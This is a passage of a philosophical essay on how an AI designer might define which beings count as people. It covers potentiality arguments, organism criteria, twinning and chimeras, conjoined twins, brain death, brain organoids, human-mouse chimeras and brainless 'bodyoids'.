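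The American philosopher Michael Tooley attacked the premise in 1972 with a thought experiment. Suppose injecting a newborn kitten with a certain chemical would make it grow up with a humanlike brain and the mental life of a human adult. Tooley thought it would not be seriously wrong to withhold the injection and kill the kitten painlessly. He then relied on a principle of *moral symmetry*: if a process has only one outcome that matters, stopping it before that outcome is no worse than deliberately not starting it, given the same motives and equally little effort. It follows that killing an injected kitten before its mind develops is not seriously wrong either. Since the injected kitten has the potential to become a person, such potential cannot give a kitten or an embryo a right to life.

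A defender of the argument can reject the symmetry on the grounds that only active potential matters, and the kitten's potential is passive before the injection and active afterwards. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the kitten gains the full moral status of an adult human at the moment of the injection, even though it still thinks and feels exactly as any other kitten does.

Elizabeth Harman discusses a related comparison in *The Potentiality Problem* (2003). Many people believe both that harming a baby matters more than similarly harming a cat and that an early embryo has no moral status. If only potential explains the difference between the baby and the cat, then an embryo, which also has potential, seems to need some status too. The two beliefs are consistent if potential affects how much a being loses by dying but not whether it counts morally. A baby and an injected kitten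 both count because they can feel, and each has a great deal to lose. An embryo that has never felt anything would have no claim, whatever its potential. This is the most promising use of potential for a designer, who would still need another criterion to decide which beings to include.

Biology challenged the second premise, creating a difficulty that Piotrowska calls the *potentiality trap*. Since scientists can clone a skin cell or reprogram it into a stem cell, a skin cell also has the potential to become a human being. A definition based on potential then includes nearly every cell in the body, which Piotrowska considers absurd. An adult has roughly three trillion cells with a nucleus, so an AI that protected every potential human being would treat a grazed knee as the loss of many of them. Piotrowska would have ethics committees consider the morally important features that an embryo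 model has already developed, instead of asking whether it is really an embryo.

The American biologist Maureen Condic had proposed a solution to this problem in 2014 by insisting on a strict meaning of *totipotency*. In Condic's sense, a totipotent cell can produce an entire organism by organising its own development. Being able to produce every type of cell is not enough, just as a pile of all the parts of a car is not a car. A skin cell cannot organise an embryo. Its nucleus can contribute to one through cloning, but only because the egg supplies material that directs development, and the result is a new entity rather than the original skin cell. Martinez Arias and colleagues note that some scientists now use the term more loosely, for a cell that can give rise to the three cell types of a blastocyst.

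Condic's distinction answers Piotrowska on the predisposition account, where a skin cell's potential is passive, but not on the possibility account, where the skin cell qualifies as soon as cloning works. Embryo models called blastoids could also undermine part of Condic's defence. In 2021 a group at Monash University reprogrammed human skin cells, which then arranged themselves into blastoids without an egg. If a blastoid ever develops to birth, material from an egg will have proved unnecessary, but organising a body will still differ from merely supplying its parts.

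### When someone controls the conditions

The predisposition account survives these arguments best, but nobody can measure a predisposition directly. Destroying a wrongly excluded embryo prevents it from developing, which tends to remove the evidence that excluding it was a mistake. Wrongly including an entity does modest harm on a strict reading of potential, mainly by delaying research, but on a loose reading it could bring medicine to a halt.

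People can also create this exclusion deliberately. Altered nuclear transfer removes an embryo's potential to develop by disabling one gene, and the Nuffield Council notes that scientists can leave out features that a model needs to develop. Some would see the result as a harmless tissue culture and others as a deliberately disabled embryo. On the possibility account, a laboratory does not need to alter anything, because it can simply wait until the period for implantation has passed.

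An AI in charge of a fertility clinic would have even more influence, since it would help decide which embryos reached a womb. If it measured potential by probability, its own plan to discard an embryo would reduce the embryo's potential almost to zero, which would make the plan look justified. The designer could prevent this by having the AI estimate the embryo's prospects as if a willing patient and a competent doctor were available. That assumption draws on the predisposition account, and someone would have to specify it in advance.

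Institutions have corrected their definitions fairly well. The European judges narrowed theirs after three years, and the ISSCR withdrew its categories after four. In both cases, outside scientists were free to report that the facts had changed, and the institution listened. An AI that kept a fixed list of entities with potential would also need to listen to outsiders who were free to report changes, because a single experiment can make the list incomplete.

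Even with a reliable test of this potential, a designer would still have to define "human being", because "can develop into a human being" depends on that definition. The phrase also does not cover adults, who have finished developing, so the designer must separately include those who are already human beings. One designer may mean a living human body and another a human mind. They will agree about almost every healthy embryo but disagree about one that will be born without most of its brain.

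## Being one living organism

Under the organism criterion, each living human organism counts once, whatever its genome and however it began. Adults meet the criterion as clearly as embryos do, so the designer needs no separate clause for them. The criterion also gives the usual answer in many cases where counting genomes does not. Adult identical twins are two organisms, and a chimera is one. A donated kidney is alive and human but is not an organism. It is hard to say what makes a mass of living cells one organism, and when it becomes one.

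### What makes cells an organism

Smith and Brogaard (2003), in *Sixteen Days*, start with six conditions for being a single thing of any kind. Such a thing can change, stays the same thing for as long as it exists, takes up space, has a complete outer boundary, has no gaps between its parts, and does not depend on another particular thing the way a smile depends on a face. A box with bricks in it meets all six, so they add four conditions for an organism. An organism has a skin or membrane that covers almost all of it and shields it from harm. Its internal states, such as temperature, have to stay within limits, and it has its own means of restoring them and of repairing its covering. A heart comes close to meeting these conditions, so a further condition excludes anything that is merely part of a larger organism.

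Condic (2016) distinguishes integration from coordination, and so makes self-maintenance central. Cells coordinate when a signalling molecule brings them into a common state. An organism integrates, which means it combines information from many sources and responds in several ways at once, according to circumstances, to keep the whole body working. HeLa cells in a flask respond to signals but do not maintain a whole, so a technician can pour half of them away without harming the rest.

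Defenders of the criterion exclude a complete hydatidiform mole on similar grounds. It grows vigorously, but its parts do nothing to build or maintain a body. This argument is convincing at ten weeks but less so at one, because the cell that becomes a mole also divides, forms an outer layer and implants in the womb. Most of the evidence that it was disorganised from the start comes from what happens later. For the first week or so, the criterion therefore excludes moles largely because of what they will fail to become, which is a judgement about potential.

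### One embryo becomes two

Identical twins raise a harder problem about the same period. An embryo can split as early as day 2 and at least as late as day 9 or 10. An argument that many philosophers have used against counting early embryos as organisms goes as follows:

1. Embryo E is one human organism.
2. E splits into two embryos, A and B, which resemble E and continue its life equally well.
3. A is not B, so E cannot be both of them.
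4. Neither has a better claim than the other to be E.
5. So E is neither A nor B.
6. So E has ceased to exist, although no cell need have died.

Critics who find the last step unbelievable reject the first step and conclude that E was never an organism. This argument applies only to embryos that split, and *Sixteen Days?* (Damschen, Gómez-Lobo and Schönecker, 2006) puts the natural rate of identical twinning at no more than 0.25 per cent. To extend the conclusion to other embryos, the critics need the further premise that anything *able* to split into two organisms is not yet one organism.

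Flatworms are good evidence against that premise. A flatworm cut in two can become two living worms, but there was plainly one worm beforehand. Damschen and colleagues make the same point with a stick, which is one stick until somebody breaks it. The comparison shows that E could have been one organism, but not what happened to E.

Skrzypek's *What Happens When the Zygote Divides?* distinguishes twelve possible answers for an embryo, E, that splits into twins, A and B. One is that E ceases to exist by dividing, as an amoeba does. Every pair of identical twins would then exist only because an earlier individual had ceased to exist, and people who regard an embryo's death as a tragedy would have a reason to mourn when they heard of a twin pregnancy. The lack of a corpse is a weaker objection, since an explosion need not leave one either. It is harder to explain why B's survival should affect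 whether A is E. If B had died during the split, A would apparently have been E, even though A's own cells would have been the same.

Skrzypek prefers to say that one twin continues E and the other budded off from it, so one is a few days older. This denies step 4, and biology may sometimes support the denial. *Mysteries of Monozygosity*, a review of why embryos split, lists several hypotheses. In the one it describes as most widely cited, cells bulge out through an opening in the egg coat, which sounds like budding. In another, two body axes form in one embryo, which sounds more like an even division. In an even division, nothing observable would identify the older twin.

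A more exotic answer is that there were two organisms all along, sharing their early stages as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This avoids both the death and the arbitrary choice, but it makes the count depend on the future. An AI counting organisms on day 5 would have to know whether the embryo would split on day 8.

A newer argument, which does not rely on twinning, comes from Lee's *I Am Not the Zygote I Came from*. Lee argues that a zygote that produced one child could naturally have produced a different one. If the zygote is identical to the child it became, it would also have been identical to the other child, and the two children would be the same person. The flatworm comparison does not answer this argument, because nothing divides. Someone who believes the child was once the zygote has to say that the other child would have been the same individual with a different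 body, much as someone raised on a different diet would have been.

### Two embryos become one

The twinning argument also works in reverse. Suppose embryos C and D fuse and grow into one person, F. This happened before the birth of Karen Keegan, a chimera whose sons' genes did not match those in her blood. C is not D, so F cannot be both. If they contributed equally, there is no more reason to identify F with one than with the other. So F is neither, and two organisms have ceased to exist without anyone observing a death. Smith and Brogaard use a related case, in which one sperm fertilises the egg and another fertilises a polar body, to argue that zygotes are not yet human individuals. If they were, two individuals would have combined to form someone who is otherwise an ordinary single person.

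The replies correspond to those about twins. Perhaps both embryos ended, or one absorbed the other and survived. Both could also survive inside F, but that would make Keegan two people, the answer that discredited the genetic count. Two things that can merge can still be separate beforehand, as Buda and Pest were before they became Budapest.

Counting organisms at birth avoids the errors that splitting and fusion cause in counting fertilisations, but it does not determine which twin is owed a promise made to the embryo before it split.

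### From fertilisation, from day 16 or from birth

Smith and Brogaard deal with twinning by adding the condition that a human organism cannot divide into two or more organisms without outside intervention. An embryo first meets this condition at gastrulation, which they place at around day 16. Before that, they say, it begins as a sticky cluster of cells that divide independently, and even later it has no mechanism for restoring stability as a whole. Gastrulation gives it a body axis, distinct layers and a boundary of its own. Splits shortly before gastrulation tend to produce conjoined twins, which Smith and Brogaard take as a sign that something fundamental is changing.

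They concede that the possibility of twinning does not by itself rule out that human organisms exist earlier, since one can accept that these organisms can divide, as amoebae can. Damschen and colleagues accept this. They object that the non-divisibility condition treats a feature of older embryos as a requirement for existing at all, when very young organisms may need more plasticity. They also argue that the early cells form a unit because the cells interact and the egg coat surrounds them.

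The egg coat is a poor reason to count the early embryo as one organism, since the embryo hatches from it within a week and keeps developing. Interaction between the cells is a better reason. Damschen and colleagues cite research on mice suggesting that where the sperm enters influences which cells later form the placenta, although other laboratories disputed this. Skrzypek quotes further evidence, collected by Liao, that after the first division one cell waits while the other divides again, and that an embryo can compensate for a removed cell. These findings count against the claim that the cells ignore one another, but they do not clearly show integration in Condic's sense, because cells that merely coordinate also exchange signals.

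Kingma (2018), in *Nine Months*, applies Smith and Brogaard's conditions to the end of pregnancy and gets a third date for when a new organism begins, which is birth. An organism must have a complete boundary separating it from other organisms. Smith and Brogaard think a foetus has one because it floats in a cavity inside its mother, like an astronaut in a spaceship, with no tube connecting them. Kingma replies that the umbilical cord is such a tube. Many organs also sit in cavities while remaining attached, and Smith and Brogaard themselves say that a cat's tail becomes a separate thing only when someone detaches it. Kingma concludes that, by their own conditions, the foetus is part of the pregnant organism until birth.

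Kingma does not endorse the conditions, and someone could reasonably drop the requirement of complete separation instead. But the three papers start from the same definition of an organism and date its beginning about nine months apart. A designer who writes "each living human organism" leaves the choice between those dates to whoever interprets the phrase.

### The 14-day limit

Lawmakers had already used individuality to set a limit on embryo research. In 1984 the Warnock committee recommended that Britain ban keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The committee considered an embryo's individual development to start when the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo rarely, if ever, becomes twins. The 1990 Act put this into law by banning keeping an embryo after the streak appears, and treated the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the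 latest.

Other considerations would have led to slightly different limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to develop. Warnock later stressed that a fixed number is practical, because laboratories can follow it and inspectors can check it without deciding what an individual is.

Opponents of embryo research reject the biological reasoning. An article in The New Atlantis argues that embryological evidence contradicts the claim, repeated by policymakers and scientists, that no human being exists before gastrulation. The timing of twinning is also less certain than the committee assumed. Embryologists usually infer when twins separated by looking at which membranes they share, on the theory that twins who split later share more. Herranz proposes instead that twins separate at the first cell division and that their membranes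 sometimes fuse afterwards. If so, an embryo would lose the ability to twin about two weeks before the legal limit.

Even if Herranz is right, the limit could remain a sensible compromise between people who would allow all embryo research and people who would allow none, though it would have less to do with individuality. Proposals to extend the limit to 28 days cannot rest on individuality at all, since by then the body plan is in place and twinning is long past.

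### Two heads on one body

Conjoined twins make organisms hard to count even after birth. According to *Conjoined Twins* (Miller, 2010), most result from the incomplete splitting of one embryo, though some forms may arise when two neighbouring embryos fuse. Abigail and Brittany Hensel, American sisters born in 1990, have separate heads on what looks like a single body. They have two hearts and two stomachs but one liver, one bloodstream and one reproductive system. Each has her own thoughts and character, feels only her own side of the body and controls only the limbs on that side.

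The sisters are central to an argument against *animalism*, the view that each of us is a human animal. The philosopher Jeff McMahan proposed the argument in 1998 and developed it with Tim Campbell in 2010. *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning* (Campbell and McMahan, 2016) starts from the natural description of the sisters as two persons and one organism. If Abigail is the organism and so is Brittany, then Abigail is Brittany, which is false. Neither sister has a better claim than the other, so neither is the organism. But they are the same kind of being as everyone else, so none of us is an organism. Campbell and McMahan suggest that a person is the part of the brain that produces consciousness, and that this part is normally inside an organism.

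The most common reply is that there are two overlapping organisms, because each sister has her own brain, spine, heart and stomach. Campbell and McMahan answer that the duplicate organs below the neck serve both sisters. If one heart failed, the other could presumably supply the whole body. *Who are “we”?* (Francescotti, 2022) also describes McMahan's extreme imaginary case, in which two faces and two upper brains share one neck, one brainstem and one set of organs. The two-organism reply has little support in that case, because so few organs are duplicated.

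Counting organisms also gives the wrong number of people in the opposite condition, *cephalopagus*, in which two bodies share a head. In one reported case, the twins had a single upper brain, two brainstems and two hearts, and died twenty minutes after delivery. Campbell and McMahan imagine a similar pair growing up with one mind and two nearly complete sets of organs. If duplicated organs make the Hensels two organisms, this pair is also two organisms, and an animalist would have to say that two people were speaking through one mouth and thinking every thought together.

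A designer could instead try counting organisms by shared metabolism, so that parts sustained by one bloodstream and one immune system belong to one organism. The results below assume that the two bodies in the cephalopagus case share much of their blood supply.

| Case | Minds | Organisms, by duplicated organs | Organisms, by shared metabolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hensel sisters | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One head, two bodies (imaginary) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
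| One person with a twin's extra leg | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each way of counting organisms matches the number of minds in one of the two difficult cases but not in the other. Choosing whichever way gives the expected answer in each case would amount to counting minds.

### Linked brains and parasitic twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian sisters born in 2006, are conjoined at the head. Each has a complete body, but a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay sensation. Their family and doctors report that one sister can sense some of what the other sees. Counting duplicated organs gives two organisms, however much experience the sisters turn out to share. This is an advantage over counting minds, which would require someone to decide how much experience two minds can share and still be two.

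The advantage can disappear with a parasitic twin. When all that remains of a twin is an extra leg, it is reasonable to count one organism and one person. In the very rare condition *craniopagus parasiticus*, the remnant is a second head, attached upside down to the first and supplied with blood by it. Surgeons removed such a head from one child this century. The head had smiled and blinked, and Campbell and McMahan could not establish whether anyone had carefully tested it for consciousness.

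Suppose a head like this had a normal brain and could talk. Some animalists, including Peter van Inwagen and Eric Olson, hold that a living head would be an organism in its own right. Campbell and McMahan reply that it could not renew or clean its blood or supply its own immune cells, so it fails the self-maintenance test that animalists use elsewhere. If they are right, an AI that counted people by counting organisms would treat a speaking person as a growth on someone else's body.

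### The case for being an animal

Animalists have other ways to respond. Stephan Blatti suggests that the Hensels are more than one organism but fewer than two. Campbell and McMahan find it hard to understand what a fraction of a living animal would be, and an official who counted this way could not say how many ballots to send the sisters. Olson is willing to say that in some such cases one person has two separate mental lives. On that view, cutting off one sister's head would terribly injure a person but kill nobody. Blatti warns against using moral reactions to settle metaphysical questions. That may be fair between philosophers, but an AI that accepted Olson's description would be free to sacrifice one sister's life for the other's comfort.

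The positive case for animalism is simpler. *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence* (DeGrazia, 2003) gives its test of identity, under which a human person and a later being are the same individual if and only if they have the same biological life. This test explains how an adult can once have been a newborn, who could not yet reason or plan. It also fits the ordinary belief that people are animals.

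Those who deny that a person is an organism have to explain how the person differs from the animal in the same chair. That animal has a working brain, so it seems to think too, which would put two thinkers in the chair instead of one. Campbell and McMahan reply that the animal thinks only by having a part that thinks, just as a car makes a noise by having a horn. *Animals, Persons and Bioethics* objects that this leaves the animal's interests unprotected. If "I" always refers to the person, the animal can never consent to its own treatment, even though the treatment might kill the animal and leave the person alive.

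In *The Metaphysical Implications of Conjoined Twinning*, Olson argues that arguments from the twin cases are either circular or add nothing to older arguments. Olson is right that much depends on whether one already counts persons by minds. But most people do count this way when they meet the Hensels, and overruling them in a specification requires a better reason than fit with a theory. Francescotti suggests that animalists can agree with most people by saying that human persons are generally animals but some conjoined twins are exceptions. This may rescue animalism, but it gives up the rule that one organism is one person.

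### Re A: a court counts to two

In 2000 the Court of Appeal in London had to decide whether conjoined twins were one person or two before ruling on whether surgeons could separate them. The girls, whom the judges called Jodie and Mary, had been born in Manchester that August, joined at the lower body. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. Doctors expected both to die within months if they stayed joined. Separation would kill Mary within minutes but give Jodie a good chance of a long life. Their parents, who were Roman Catholic, refused consent, so the hospital asked the courts for permission.

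If the twins were one person, the operation would remove a failing part of her body. If they were two, it would kill one of them, and the surgeons would need a defence to murder. Their shared metabolism is a reason to count them as one, since a single heart sustained both girls. Lord Justice Ward, without first developing a theory of organisms, thought it contrary to common sense to deny that Mary was alive or that there were two persons. His two colleagues agreed that the law of murder protected Mary.

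The court then allowed the operation, though the judges justified it differently. Ward compared it to defending Jodie, since Mary was draining her life. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, because the operation would prevent an otherwise inevitable and irreparable evil, go no further than it had to and do no disproportionate harm. The surgeons operated that November. Mary died and Jodie survived.

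The philosopher Luke Kallberg argues that separating conjoined twins is unethical until their developing personalities give some reliable sign of whether they want it. This is a strong objection when both twins can live into childhood. Jodie and Mary were not expected to live long enough to give such a sign, so waiting was also a choice about who would die.

Counting the twins as two patients meant that someone had to justify Mary's death, though it did not decide the case. Mary had her own lawyers, and the court weighed her interests separately from her sister's. An AI that had counted the twins as one patient would have had no reason to represent Mary or consider her interests separately.

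### Where the criterion works and how it fails

Being one living organism is most useful as a criterion for tracking a person over time. An AI that follows one living body will not mistake an amputated limb or a clone for the person it is meant to serve. If the AI has continuous observation or good records, this solves the problem that the 2015 reply raised about recognising the same person later. Gradual replacement of body parts need not prevent this tracking. Liao (2009), in *Twinning, Inorganic Replacement, and the Organism View*, argues that someone who thinks we are organisms can also accept that we could survive inorganic replacement.

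The criterion is reliable for counting nearly everyone after birth. Conjoined twins who can speak will object if an AI gives them one vote, but a conscious parasitic head that cannot speak has no way to object. Of its three uses, the criterion is weakest for deciding whom to include. It excludes cell cultures and donated organs, but people disagree by nine months about when it starts to apply, and it may still include a body whose brain has died.

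Most errors in counting adults do little damage because conjoined twins are rare, but a single error can be fatal. If an AI classes a second person as surplus tissue, it may approve an operation that kills them. This can't be undone, so when the count is in doubt, someone other than the AI should decide before any surgery.

How easily people can exploit the criterion depends on when it says an organism begins. If organisms begin at fertilisation, a laboratory can raise the count by making embryos, as it could under a genetic rule, and also by splitting embryos it already has. Researchers at George Washington University split abnormal human embryos in 1993. If organisms begin at birth, every addition requires a pregnancy. A designer could use birth for votes and rations and an earlier date for protection from harm, as many legal systems do. Correcting either date would require only a small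 amendment.

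## Having a mind

An AI that decides whom to serve by counting living organisms may go on protecting a body whose brain has died, and it may miss a second person in a shared body, as with some conjoined twins. A designer can avoid both mistakes by having the AI serve anything with the right sort of mind, regardless of how it began or what it is made of. Philosophers disagree about which sort of mind qualifies.

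### Experience, reasoning and agency

The least demanding proposal requires only a capacity for experience. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, distinguish *consciousness*, which is having any experiences, from *sentience*, which is having experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours but never liked or minded anything would be conscious without being sentient. Jeremy Bentham made the capacity to suffer the test for moral consideration in 1789, and Peter Singer is its best-known modern defender. The view that sentience is enough to make something a moral patient is now close to orthodoxy. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that consciousness alone is enough, which is more controversial.

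Other philosophers require reasoning or self-awareness, at least for the strongest protections. John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. In the 1972 article that introduced the injected kitten, Michael Tooley argued that only a being with a concept of itself as lasting through time has a right to life.

A third criterion is agency, which means having goals and pursuing them. A wasp does this in a weak sense, so supporters of the criterion usually require more. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, use the term *robust agency* and suggest that certain forms of planning, reasoning and selecting actions might be enough for it.

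In humans, agency comes together with feeling. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, considers what would follow if it did not. Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot, reflects on her reasons, judges reliably what is worth doing, understands her situation and has never been manipulated. Mogensen argues roughly as follows:

1. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it can have affective states, such as emotions, moods and pains.
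2. Nothing in the description of Artemis requires her to have any.
3. So she could govern her own life although nothing is good or bad for her.
4. We owe respect to a being's authority over its own life even when respecting it does nothing for the being's welfare.
5. So Artemis would have moral standing.

The first step relies on the idea that something can be good for someone only if it appeals to them at least a little. Some philosophers reject this because they think some things, such as achievement, are good for people whatever they feel. But if they are right, Artemis may have welfare too, and her claim to membership becomes stronger. A critic would do better to attack the fourth step by arguing that we respect people's choices because they care how their lives go.

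Artemis can run a life but cannot suffer, the reverse of a newborn. An AI could take instructions from Artemis even though she has no welfare to protect, and it should protect the newborn without waiting for instructions. Experience is therefore a natural criterion for deciding whose welfare an AI should protect, and agency is a natural criterion for choosing its principals.

### The argument from marginal cases

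The criteria give different results for humans at the beginning and end of life.

| Case | Experience | Reasoning or self-awareness | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Yes | No | Very simple |
| Person with advanced dementia | Yes | Mostly lost | Simple |
| Infant with anencephaly | Probably not | No | No |
| Body with a dead brain, on a ventilator | No | No | No |
| Adult chimpanzee | Yes | Some | Yes |

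(Infants with *anencephaly* are born without most of the brain, though part of the brainstem may work, and they usually die within days.)

The chimpanzee is in the table because of an old argument that philosophers call the *argument from marginal cases*. Many chimpanzees recognise themselves in a mirror, which children usually start to do at about eighteen months. If self-awareness is the criterion, the group includes the chimpanzee but not the newborn. A designer can lower the threshold until every newborn qualifies, but then a great many animals qualify as well. In general, if *h* is the lowest level of some mental capacity found in any human, a threshold that includes all humans cannot be higher than *h*, and it will include every animal that reaches *h*.

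A body with a dead brain has no mental capacity. If it is still a living human, then *h* is zero, and any mental threshold low enough to include every living human body would also include lettuces.

Singer accepts the conclusion about animals and argues that their suffering deserves the same consideration as similar suffering in humans. A designer could accept it too, at least for protection from harm. Whether animals should also have a say in what an AI does is a separate question. The main alternative is to judge individuals by their kind. The philosopher Carl Cohen wrote in 1986 that the capacity for moral judgement is not a test to give to humans one at a time. Humans who lack it still belong to a kind whose members normally have it, and Cohen thinks this is enough to give them rights. Grau takes a similar approach in preferring species membership to Liao's genetic account.

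This reply matches what most people believe about infants, but it is hard to explain why the abilities of other members of a kind should settle how to treat an individual. Humans can normally see, but nobody infers that a blind person should have a driving licence. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee that learned to read, discussed science and asked to attend university. It would be absurd to turn it away because chimpanzees normally can't read. A defender can answer that belonging to a rational kind is sufficient for status but not necessary, so the chimpanzee qualifies through its own abilities. Belonging to a rational kind is then one of two ways to qualify, and it still needs a justification. It would also give status to anencephalic infants and, unless they count as dead, bodies whose brains have died.

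### When the mind dies before the body

Most countries let doctors declare a patient dead when the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, while Britain uses the death of the brainstem. In *The Metaphysics of Brain Death*, McMahan calls the whole-brain standard an unstable compromise. It attracts both people who think someone is gone once consciousness is lost for good and people who think an organism dies when its parts stop working together, but McMahan argues that it fits neither belief.

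A body with a dead brain can keep functioning on a ventilator for more than three months. Doctors have sustained the bodies of some pregnant women this way until the baby could be delivered, and McMahan finds it implausible that those babies grew inside a corpse. Needing a ventilator doesn't make a body dead, since some fully conscious people also need one because of damage to the part of the brainstem that controls breathing. An early embryo is plainly alive, though it has no brain.

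Loss of consciousness does not require the death of the whole brain either. If an injury destroys the cerebral hemispheres, the large upper part of the brain, but spares the brainstem, the body may breathe unaided for years without being conscious. McMahan concludes that there are two deaths. The organism dies when its parts permanently stop working together, and the person dies when too little of the hemispheres survives to produce consciousness, even in principle. McMahan concedes that nobody who separates the person from the organism has adequately explained how the two are related.

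The phrase "in principle" separates patients who may look alike. A structure in the brainstem, the reticular formation, seems to work as an on–off switch for consciousness. If a patient's switch is broken but the hemispheres are intact, the person still exists, although no doctor can wake them, whereas a patient whose hemispheres are destroyed is gone. McMahan sees no great moral difference between the two cases while both comas are irreversible in practice. But an AI may still be in charge when someone learns to repair the switch, so treating the first patient as already gone could mean letting someone die who could later have been woken.

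McMahan's account also gives a way to track people through dementia. On a rival theory from Michael Green and Daniel Wikler, a person survives only while the brain preserves the organisation that links memories and character. Late in Alzheimer's disease, that organisation breaks down while the patient can still feel. McMahan asks what a newly diagnosed patient should think on learning that their body will undergo terrible pain after their memories have gone. It seems reasonable to dread it, which suggests that the patient will be the one in pain. The rival theory also implies that a new subject appears at some point during the illness, so an AI that used it would have to start treating the patient as a different person.

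McMahan holds that an anencephalic infant never had a mind, and describes such infants as "permanently unoccupied human organisms". On this view, there would be even fewer objections to using their organs than to using those of someone who had died as a person, since nobody ever had wishes about the body. The argument depends on consciousness being impossible without the cerebral hemispheres. McMahan thinks a brainstem alone is very unlikely to support consciousness, but some evidence suggests otherwise. The neuroscientist Björn Merker reported in 2007 that some children whose hemispheres were almost entirely missing smiled, laughed and preferred familiar people. Those children have more brain than most anencephalic infants, so the evidence is indirect, but it is enough to make the absence of a mind in anencephalic infants a matter of probability.

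Doctors can also be wrong about patients whose hemispheres have survived. In a 2024 study, researchers asked 241 people with severe brain injuries to imagine actions such as playing tennis. None of them visibly responded to commands, but brain recordings showed that 60 were imagining the actions.

McMahan also imagined a living brain outside its body, and a company called Bexorg has since come fairly close. Irzyk (2026), in *This Week In Science*, describes how the company, which grew out of research at Yale, connects brains from dead donors to machines that pump oxygenated fluid through them. The neurons show very little coordinated firing, and Bexorg keeps the brains under anaesthetic to reduce electrical activity further. This is a sensible precaution against suffering, but it doesn't mean the mind has gone, because a surgical patient under anaesthetic still has one.

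### Brain tissue in dishes and in mice

Brain *organoids* are clumps of tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from stem cells. They have a human genome and develop some of a brain's cell types and connections, but they have no body. Tangermann (2026) reports in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* that one group kept some growing for five years. In 2019 another team found electrical rhythms in organoids that resembled some features of recordings from premature babies. The resemblance is suggestive, but a premature baby's brain does more than produce these rhythms.

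An organoid in a dish has no senses and nothing to act on, so researchers have given cultured neurons substitutes for both. In 2022 a team in Melbourne linked a layer of cultured neurons to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*, and the cells got better at returning the ball. The team called this sentience, meaning adaptive responses to sensory signals, but other scientists objected to the word. The culture would meet a criterion based on weak agency but probably not one based on felt experience.

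A rodent can also supply the senses and body that a brain organoid lacks. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, put human organoids into the brains of rats. The human cells responded to signals from the rats' senses, and activating the cells with light could drive the rats to seek a reward.

In September 2026 a Stanford group led by Sergiu Pașca reported going much further with mice. Human neurons develop about twenty times more slowly than mouse neurons, which had always taken up the space first. The group therefore bred mice without most of the cerebral cortex and filled the gap with human tissue. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that this removed about 14 million mouse neurons and added 4 million human ones. The human cells formed working connections with the rest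 of the brain and the spinal cord, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026). The mice with human tissue did better at memory tasks and in dealing with other mice than those left with the gap, but they had trouble walking after a shortage of oxygen, which ordinary mice tolerate.

These mice are cross-species chimeras, and they make people uneasy because the added cells are human and in the brain. If the criterion is having a mind, the origin of the cells is irrelevant. A human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, four thousand times as many as these mice received, and the human cells did not form the usual layers, so there is little reason to think that the mice have human thoughts. We have good reason to think that they can suffer, but the same is true of ordinary mice, so an AI that protected sentient beings would have to protect ordinary mice too.

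The group stopped the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, before they could form a connection that some researchers treat as a hallmark of consciousness. Nita Farahany, a law professor on the project's outside ethics board, agreed with the decision but wondered whether ending the study protects a being that is on its way to becoming conscious or deprives it of something. This brings back the argument from potential. If only experience counts, stopping early wrongs nobody, provided that the hallmark is the right one.

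Cara (2026), in *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before*, writes that it is unclear how scientists could tell when human brain tissue grown in a mouse had begun to feel anything. Britain is starting to write guidance, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* sets out a plan for the council to lead the work.

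### Bodies without brains

Organoids are brain tissue without a body, and three Stanford scholars have proposed the opposite, a body with no possibility of consciousness or perception. *Ethically Sourced "Spare" Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) discusses growing human and animal "bodyoids" of this kind from stem cells. Human ones could supply organs for transplant and be used to test drugs, and animal ones could supply meat.

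Nobody can do this yet, and the people who proposed it say so themselves, as The Free Press' critical article *Scientists Want to Make Real-Life Zombies* (2025) acknowledges. They expect it to take a combination of stem cells, gene editing and artificial wombs. Futurism's *Meat Space* describes R3 Bio, a startup raising money to grow monkey "organ sacks" with every typical organ except a brain. It also relays an MIT Technology Review investigation reporting that the founders privately hoped to make brainless human clones. According to Silicon Canals, R3 Bio called allegations that it intended to create human clones "categorically false".

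A bodyoid would have a human genome and might be a living organism, so it would qualify for protection under several biological criteria. It would also qualify under the argument from kinds, since it belongs to the human species as much as an anencephalic infant does. But under every mental criterion, it would count only as tissue. Henry Greely, who co-wrote the bodyoid proposal, said in Wired's *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow ‘Organ Sacks’ to Replace Animal Testing* (2026) that people would be fairly comfortable thinking that an entity with no brain at all cannot feel pain.

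The argument depends mostly on the body having no brain at all. A scan could confirm this, and nearly every scientific theory of consciousness would then imply that the body had no experiences. But a body without a brainstem cannot breathe or regulate itself properly, so a company would have a commercial reason to leave some of the brainstem in. It is much harder to be confident that such a body would have no experiences, because the children Merker described had brainstems but little or no cortex, and they still seemed to be conscious. The same company would probably also measure whether too much of the brain remained.

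### Why nobody can check

Scientists can measure a good deal about consciousness in people who can talk. In one test, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and calculate how complex the electrical response is. The score is high in people who are awake or dreaming and low in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics. Researchers can link these scores to experience because volunteers could say afterwards whether they had experienced anything. An organoid can't report what it experiences, if anything, so nobody knows what score would indicate that it was having an experience.

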